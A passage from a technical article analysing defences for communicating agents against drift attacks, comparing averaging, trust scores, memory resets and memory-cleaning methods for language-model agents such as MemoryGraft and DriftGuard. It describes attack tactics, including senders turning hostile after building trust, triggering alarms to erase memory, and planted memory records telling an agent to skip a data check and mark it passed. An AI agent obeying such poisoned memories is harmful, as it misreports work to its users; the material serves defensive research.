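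The quantity being averaged also has to change slowly. In training, the server controls how fast it changes through the step size, but a team can't control how fast the world changes. If a raft moves 10 centimetres per step, a running average of its position with β = 0.9 lags 90 centimetres behind, nearly as much as the one-metre error that drone 5 causes. With β = 0.99, the lag is 9.9 metres.

Averaging delays urgent news in the same way. Suppose a teammate changes its message from 0 to 1 when it sees an obstacle, and the receiver brakes once the average passes 0.5. The receiver brakes after seven steps with β = 0.9 but after 69 with β = 0.99, and by then a car would probably have hit the obstacle.

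Averaging also removes noise much more slowly if the noise persists. Workers draw a new random batch in each round, whereas a drone viewing the same ground through the same haze tends to repeat its mistake. If 90 per cent of each error carries over to the next step, averaging 100 reports reduces the noise only from a standard deviation of 0.5 to about 0.2. A bias of 0.1 is then half a standard deviation, instead of the two it would be if the errors were independent. Agents may also have fewer steps to average over. A FoodCollector episode lasts 200 steps, while one CIFAR-10 run by Özfatura and colleagues lasted 6,250 rounds.

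Fixed identities are easier to justify, since whoever builds a team of five drones can register all five and give each its own credentials. But the threat model that Sun and colleagues use for AME lets the attacker alter different messages in each round. Suppose an outsider with access to five links adds a bias of 0.1 to one link per round, taking each in turn. Each sender's record then shows an average bias of only 0.02, less than half the remaining noise of 0.05, although the receiver still gets a biased message every round. Having each sender compute its own average, as in worker momentum, would avoid this as long as the outsider alters only the messages and not the senders' memories. In an open team, a compromised sender might instead leave and return under a new name with a clean record.

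A sender can also behave honestly until the receiver trusts it, then begin to bias its messages. This is easier if the receiver averages the sender's whole history. If a bias of 0.1 begins after 100 honest rounds, the average bias 100 rounds later is 0.05, or 1.4 standard deviations of the noise left after averaging. Over only the last 100 rounds, the average bias is the full 0.1, or two standard deviations. Allen-Zhu and colleagues detected an attacker that started late partly because their records cover limited windows, but a receiver needs time to collect new evidence after each change in behaviour.

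### Using the record to judge the sender

Many of these problems arise because the receiver acts on an average of old messages. It could act on the current message instead and use the history only to decide how far to trust or correct the sender. For each sender, the receiver would predict the next message, subtract the prediction from what arrives, and average the residuals:

new average residual = β × old average residual + (1 − β) × (message − prediction).

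If the prediction allows for the raft's movement, the average doesn't lag behind the raft. If it also allows for what each teammate can see from its position, lasting differences in viewpoint largely drop out of the average. The receiver doesn't average the message it acts on, so urgent news gets through immediately. When β is 0.99, a single report 2 units from the prediction moves the average residual by 0.02, whereas a constant bias of 0.1 eventually moves it by 0.1. The receiver could then subtract the average residual from that sender's messages or give the sender less weight.

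The difficulty is that the prediction can drift, just as a CUSUM's reference can. For messages with a fixed meaning, such as positions, an engineer could write down what a teammate should see. For learned messages, the receiver would need a second network trained to predict each teammate's messages under safe conditions.

A stored residual has an advantage when a teammate stops sending messages. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) studies training in which only some workers take part in each round and the server reuses the stored momentum of the others. With 20 workers and no attackers, reusing momentum did better than a standard method, despite the risk of relying on old information. A teammate's average residual from 20 steps ago is still informative because it describes the sender rather than the scene, while a position report of the same age may be useless.

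The receiver could also keep a decaying trust score for each sender, moving it 5 per cent of the way towards 1 when the sender passes a check and 5 per cent of the way towards 0 when it fails. After 100 honest rounds the score is close to 1, but it drops below one half if the sender then fails 14 checks in a row. If the score were the share of all past checks the sender had passed, the same drop would take more than 100 failures.

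However, the checks have to use the average residual or a cumulative test, because drone 5 would pass any check on single messages and keep full trust throughout the attack.

Decay also lets the attacker drift further, because older evidence counts for less. In the earlier example, a single test over 1,000 steps allowed a total drift of about 95. Under the same rule, ten separate windows of 100 steps allow 30 each, or 300 in all. Shorter records make it quicker to detect a sender that turns hostile and let an honest one recover from a fault, but they allow more slow drift.

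Karimireddy and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, and Özfatura and colleagues tested their methods on image classifiers, not on communicating agents. AME, R-MACRL and ADMAC were tested on communicating agents, but none of them judges a teammate by its record over time. Other researchers may have tried trust scores in such teams. The success of sender histories in training makes them worth testing against drift, but it doesn't show that averaged residuals or decaying trust would protect a team of recurrent agents that see different things.

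## Resetting and shortening memory

A receiver that keeps a sender history can learn which teammate to distrust, but the errors from that teammate's old messages remain in its hidden state. To remove them, the receiver has to forget, either gradually, through a lower retention factor, or abruptly, through a reset that replaces part or all of the hidden state with a value that earlier messages did not influence.

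| Measure | What it limits | What the receiver loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset every N steps | The error to what N steps of bias can cause | Everything from before the last reset, including its own observations |
| Full reset on an alarm | The error to what builds up before the alarm | Everything, but only when an alarm goes off |
| Partial reset of the numbers that messages feed | The error in those numbers | What teammates reported |
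| Permanently lower retention factor | The level at which the error settles | A larger share of everything, at every step |

No published work seems to have tested any of these measures against a drift attack on communicating agents, so the comparison below is based on the error recursion.

### How much forgetting is enough

With a bias of 0.1 per step and a retention factor of a = 0.99, the error approaches 10 if memory is never reset. A full reset every 20 steps limits the error to 10 × (1 − 0.99^20), or about 1.8, however long the episode lasts. With perfect memory (a = 1), the same resets would limit it to 2. But resets also erase useful information, such as a clue the receiver picked up 30 steps ago.

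Without any resets, a retention factor of 0.945 would also keep the error below 1.8, but 18 per cent of the clue would remain after 30 steps. A clue that survives the resets keeps 74 per cent of its strength over the same period. The table gives this comparison for other reset intervals.

| Reset interval | Largest error | Chance that a 30-step-old clue survives | Retention factor with the same largest error | Share of the clue it leaves |
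|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1.8 | 0 | 0.945 | 18% |
| 50 steps | 3.9 | 40% | 0.975 | 46% |
| 100 steps | 6.3 | 70% | 0.984 | 62% |
| No resets | 10 | 100% | 0.99 | 74% |

The error under resets is usually well below its peak, so resets can have a lower average error even though they look worse here. With a reset every 20 steps, the error averages about 1.0, while the error for the memory with a = 0.945 stays near 1.8 throughout.

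Each task also has a best retention factor, a. If the receiver must remember a clue for n steps, the ratio of the remaining clue to the accumulated error is proportional to a^n × (1 − a), which is largest at a = n/(n + 1). For 30 steps, that is 0.968. The memory then keeps 37 per cent of the clue, and the error settles at 3.1. For a clue of size 1, the error is still eight times the remaining clue, so tuning the retention factor can't solve the problem alone.

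These figures assume that the memory adds up its messages. If it averages them, as drone 1's estimate does, lowering the retention factor doesn't help, because the estimate then reaches the false median, one metre off, sooner. Lowering the factor also makes the estimate noisier. If each median has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.23 with an update gate of 0.1 and 0.58 with a gate of 0.5. A periodic reset does help an averaging memory if it restores a correct value. With a gate of 0.1 and a reset every five steps, drone 1's error would never exceed 41 centimetres.

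The errors given so far also leave out the harm that forgetting does, because they are measured against an unattacked run that resets at the same moments, and both runs may be wrong. Suppose drone 1 resets its estimate to zero, the usual starting value of a hidden state. The beacon is at 11 metres, so the reset removes an error of at most 1 metre but creates one of 11 metres. The estimate then needs 24 steps to return to 11 metres.

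### Alarms, partial resets and schedules

Resetting only on an alarm preserves far more memory. The CUSUM test described earlier gives a false alarm about once in 540 steps, so an honest team would rarely lose its memory. However, if honest noise has a standard deviation of 1, the test takes about 190 steps on average to detect a bias of 0.1. By then the error has reached about 8.5 out of a possible 10, so the reset comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

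An attacker can also use the alarm to erase the receiver's memory. One message with a deviation of 11 is enough to set off that test, so a compromised sender could wait until the receiver has learned something important and then trigger a reset. The receiver should therefore not only reset but also ignore the sender that caused the alarm, or at least give it less weight.

A partial reset works well only if the designers have kept messages separate from the rest of the agent's memory. The receiver can then clear the messages without losing its own observations, as it could with a separate message network like the one Liu and colleagues describe for delayed messages. TarMAC mixes messages and observations in one hidden state. Errors can also spread beyond the numbers that messages feed directly. In the earlier example of two connected numbers, messages fed only the second, but clearing that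 number every 20 steps lowers the first number's eventual error only from 10 to about 9.

Choosing the numbers by what they store may work better than choosing them by their inputs. Yang and colleagues changed their backdoored agent's destination through only a few long-lasting numbers, but they first had to find those numbers by comparing runs with and without the trigger.

A predictable reset schedule helps the attacker. With a reset every 20 steps, the error is above 1.5 only in the last four steps of each cycle, and an attacker who knows this can try to force an important decision then. Drawing each interval at random between 10 and 30 steps hides the time of the next reset but raises the largest possible error from 1.8 to 2.6. Resetting with a probability of 1 in 20 at every step is even harder to predict, but it puts no firm limit on the length of an interval, and about a third last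 longer than 20 steps.

### Where the new value comes from

The quickest way to refill an empty memory is to ask the team. After 20 rounds of the raft example, drone 1's estimate was off by 8 metres, and its four teammates' reports were off by 9, 11, 11 and 12 metres. If drone 1 clears its memory and adopts their median, its error rises from 8 metres to 11. This isn't strictly a reset, because the teammates' current reports are still influenced by everything drone 5 sent before.

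Refilling memory from messages after a reset also makes a single lie more powerful. Suppose an averaging memory has its update gate at 0.01, and the attacker shifts the median by one metre once every 20 steps. Without resets, the average error is only 5 centimetres. If the receiver resets its memory to the median at exactly those steps, the error jumps to a metre each time and is still 83 centimetres just before the next reset. The attacker can be honest for the other 19 steps, so its record contains few lies.

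The agent's own sensors are a clean source, though they may be less accurate than reports from an honest team. A single sighting with a typical error of 3 metres is worse than five good reports, but much better than a shared estimate that is 11 metres off.

One agent's reset doesn't last if its teammates keep the old belief. Suppose a perfect sighting brings drone 1's error to zero in round 20, and the drone then goes back to averaging with the others. Its error is 4.5 metres after one round, 7 after two and 8.5 after three, which is worse than before the reset. For the correction to last, the honest drones would all have to reset at about the same time, each from its own sensors, or drone 1 would have to give its own sighting much more weight than it gives the median.

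When drone 1 is in cloud and cannot see the raft, it could rebuild its hidden state without the influence of false messages by keeping a log of its own observations and rerunning its network on them with all messages left out. The rebuilt estimate of the raft's position could be out of date. If the raft moves 10 centimetres per step and the drone last saw it 100 steps ago, the estimate could be off by 10 metres, which is as far as the attack pushed the team. The network would also need training to work without messages, and the drone would still have made the logged observations from wherever false messages had led it.

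A reset also doesn't bring the drone back on course. In the crosswind example, a reset as soon as the attack stops would prevent only the last 9 of the 100 metres that drone 1 drifts off course.

*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) shows that an attack's effects can persist in much besides the network's memory. It studies robots after an adversarial image patch that altered their actions is removed. Resuming a run from exactly the same point required copying the simulator's state, the controller's variables, the last observation and other variables that a standard simulator snapshot omits. Clearing a hidden state would change only the controller's variables.

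### Memory as a defence

Old information can be a liability, but an agent also needs it to recognise a lie. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with an agent in a small grid world. The agent has the best possible policy for normal conditions, with no neural network that could make mistakes. When an attacker shifts the position it observes by one square at a time, the agent repeatedly walks into traps. A controller with only eight memory states almost completely removes the effect, because against a fixed attacker each false observation still gives some information about the true position, and several observations together give more.

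They then trained four simulated robots with feed-forward networks and with LSTMs. Some of the agents trained against an attacker that learned alongside them. The table gives the lowest average reward under six types of attack on the robots' observations.

| Robot | Feed-forward, ordinary training | LSTM, ordinary training | Feed-forward, trained against attacker | LSTM, trained against attacker |
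|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

When trained against an attacker, the LSTM did better on all four robots, although the gap on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between episodes. Without such training, it made little difference, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that an LSTM alone cannot improve robustness. Memory wasn't the most effective ingredient on every robot. An existing method that makes a feed-forward network respond smoothly to small changes scored 2,511 on Ant and 3,028 on HalfCheetah. Combining an LSTM, a learned attacker and a smoothness penalty gave the best overall results.

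The attacks changed a single agent's observations, not messages from teammates. The theory of the optimal attack also assumes a victim without memory, so the attacks on the LSTM agents may have been further from the worst case than the attacks on the other agents. The results show that an agent can learn to use its memory to resist false inputs, but they don't show that this works against an attacker who targets the memory.

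In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), the agent uses memory more explicitly, by keeping a set of all the states it could be in. Suppose it knows that an attacker can shift its observed position by at most 2 metres. If it observes 10, it must be between 8 and 12. After it moves one metre east, it must be between 9 and 13. If it then observes 14, it must also be between 12 and 16, which leaves 12 to 13. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome across the remaining states.

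A constant bias never produces such a contradiction. If the attacker always adds 2 metres, the observations move exactly as the agent does, and the set stays 4 metres wide. But the set always contains the true position, so the error can't build up. This would help a receiver that takes a median of position reports and knows how far the attacker can shift it. With reports of movement, the set would have to widen at every step. If each median could be off by 10 centimetres either way, the receiver would know the raft's position only to within 10 metres after 100 steps. That is no more accurate than a drifted estimate, but the receiver would know how uncertain it was.

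Computing the exact set takes too much computation in large environments, so the experiments replace it with guesses from a recurrent network, which aren't guaranteed to include the true state. On a continuous grid world with gold to reach and a bomb to avoid, the agent's average reward under a strong attack was −71 with worst-case planning alone, 46 with the belief alone and 176 with both. Each average covers only ten episodes, and the result for the belief alone varied widely. Sun and Zheng list attacks that manipulate the agent's belief as an open problem, and a drift attack might be one.

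*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk more clearly. It tested attacks on four agents of the Dreamer family in 20 simulated control tasks. These agents keep a recurrent estimate of the world's state and use it to predict what will happen next. One attack tries to push that estimate as far as possible from its correct value. The tests also varied whether attacks altered every camera image, every nth image or the images in one half of the episode. Early and frequent attacks did especially severe damage. Errors persisting in memory would explain this, but an early attack also puts the robot in a bad position for the rest of the episode. The defences tested compress, smooth or add noise to the images. They recovered little of the lost performance once the attacker took them into account, and none of them resets the memory.

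**Memory protects a receiver when it holds evidence the attacker could not influence, but makes the receiver more vulnerable when most of it comes from the attacker's messages.** For example, drone 1 is safer if it remembers its last clear view of the beacon and forgets a hundred reports from drone 5. A full reset or a lower retention factor does not distinguish between these two kinds of memory.

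### Cleaning the memories of language-model agents

Language-model agents store memories as separate pieces of text, which makes it possible to remove some and keep others. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked an agent that saves records of successful tasks and looks up similar ones when it gets a new task. The attacker supplies an ordinary-looking document containing code. Running this code creates a memory store with 100 harmless records and 10 bad ones, such as one advising the agent to skip a data check and mark it as passed.

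Srivastava and He then gave the GPT-4o agent 12 routine requests. The bad records made up 9 per cent of the store but 48 per cent (23 of 48) of the records the agent retrieved. They stay on disk and return in later sessions until someone purges or rebuilds the store. The experiment measured only what the agent retrieved, not how often it followed the bad advice. It also tested a single large insertion that persists, rather than a series of small biases that add up.

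The defences in *MemoryGraft* are only proposals. In one, the agent signs each record of its own successful work with a secret key and ignores records without a valid signature. This would keep out records that an attacker writes directly. But if a false message leads the agent to a wrong conclusion that passes its checks, the agent will sign that conclusion.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called SSGM, which they have not tested. The agent works with a memory it can rewrite and also keeps an append-only log of raw observations. Every N steps, it corrects the working memory against the log. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after T steps can reach Tε without corrections. With corrections, it stays below Nε plus any error the correction leaves behind. Nε is also the limit for a periodic reset of a perfect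 memory, and it equals 2 when ε = 0.1 and N = 20.

The theorem assumes that the correction works, which is difficult to achieve against a drift attack. A log of raw observations is a good reference if the errors come from the agent's own careless summaries. But if they come from a teammate's messages, the log contains those messages word for word, and correcting the memory against it restores the errors. SSGM also checks each new memory for contradictions with a protected set of core facts, but a small shift would pass both this check and ADMAC's.

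SSGM also lets memories expire, depending on how long ago the agent last retrieved them successfully. A false record that the agent looks up often would never expire, and *MemoryGraft*'s records came up in nearly half of all retrievals. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that SSGM's checks slow the agent down, and that strict checks can make it reject real changes, such as a user's new address.

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a more selective method. During training, they stop an agent just before an action and let it finish the task twice, once with its memories as they are and once with a single memory rewritten to remove any suspicious instruction. If the rewrite changes the agent's action, stops an attack or a rule violation, or rescues a failed task, that memory was a cause of the problem. They do this three times for each memory and take a majority vote. A smaller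 model then learns to predict the outcome without the replays. In use, it scores every retrieved memory, and another model rewrites those with high scores.

The table shows results, in per cent, on Mem2ActBench, one of three test sets. Direct Override adds open instructions to the memory, and Sleeper Memory plants entries that take effect only when a certain topic comes up.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DriftGuard | Task success, no defence | Task success, DriftGuard |
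|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Override | 46.7 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 77.3 |
| MemoryGraft | 48.3 | 4.2 | 38.3 | 75.1 |
| Sleeper Memory | 77.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 56.1 |

DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task. Task success rose less on the other two test sets. On STATE-Bench, for example, it rose from 48.4 to 53.1 per cent under MemoryGraft.

Setting the rewriting threshold involves a trade-off like the one between a partial and a full reset. Pan and colleagues found that task success collapsed when the threshold was so low that the system rewrote nearly every memory. With a threshold so high that it rewrote almost none, attacks succeeded about as often as without a defence. Harmful memories are also still hard to identify. On the most difficult detection test, a setting that wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless memories finds only about half of the harmful ones.

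Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines memories one at a time and misses interactions between them. A drift attack depends entirely on the combined effect of many memories. Suppose the receiver makes a wrong decision once its error reaches 2, and 100 false messages have each added 0.1, for a total error of 10. Removing any one message leaves an error of 9.9 and the same wrong decision, so every message looks harmless when examined alone.

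Removing all of one sender's messages would avoid this. A receiver with four teammates could log its observations and messages, then run its network over the log four times, leaving out a different teammate each time. If the decision changed only when it left out drone 5, the receiver would have a reason to suspect drone 5. It would also have a hidden state computed without drone 5's messages. But leaving out an honest teammate with unique information would have the same effect, and the other teammates' logged messages might already contain drone 5's errors.
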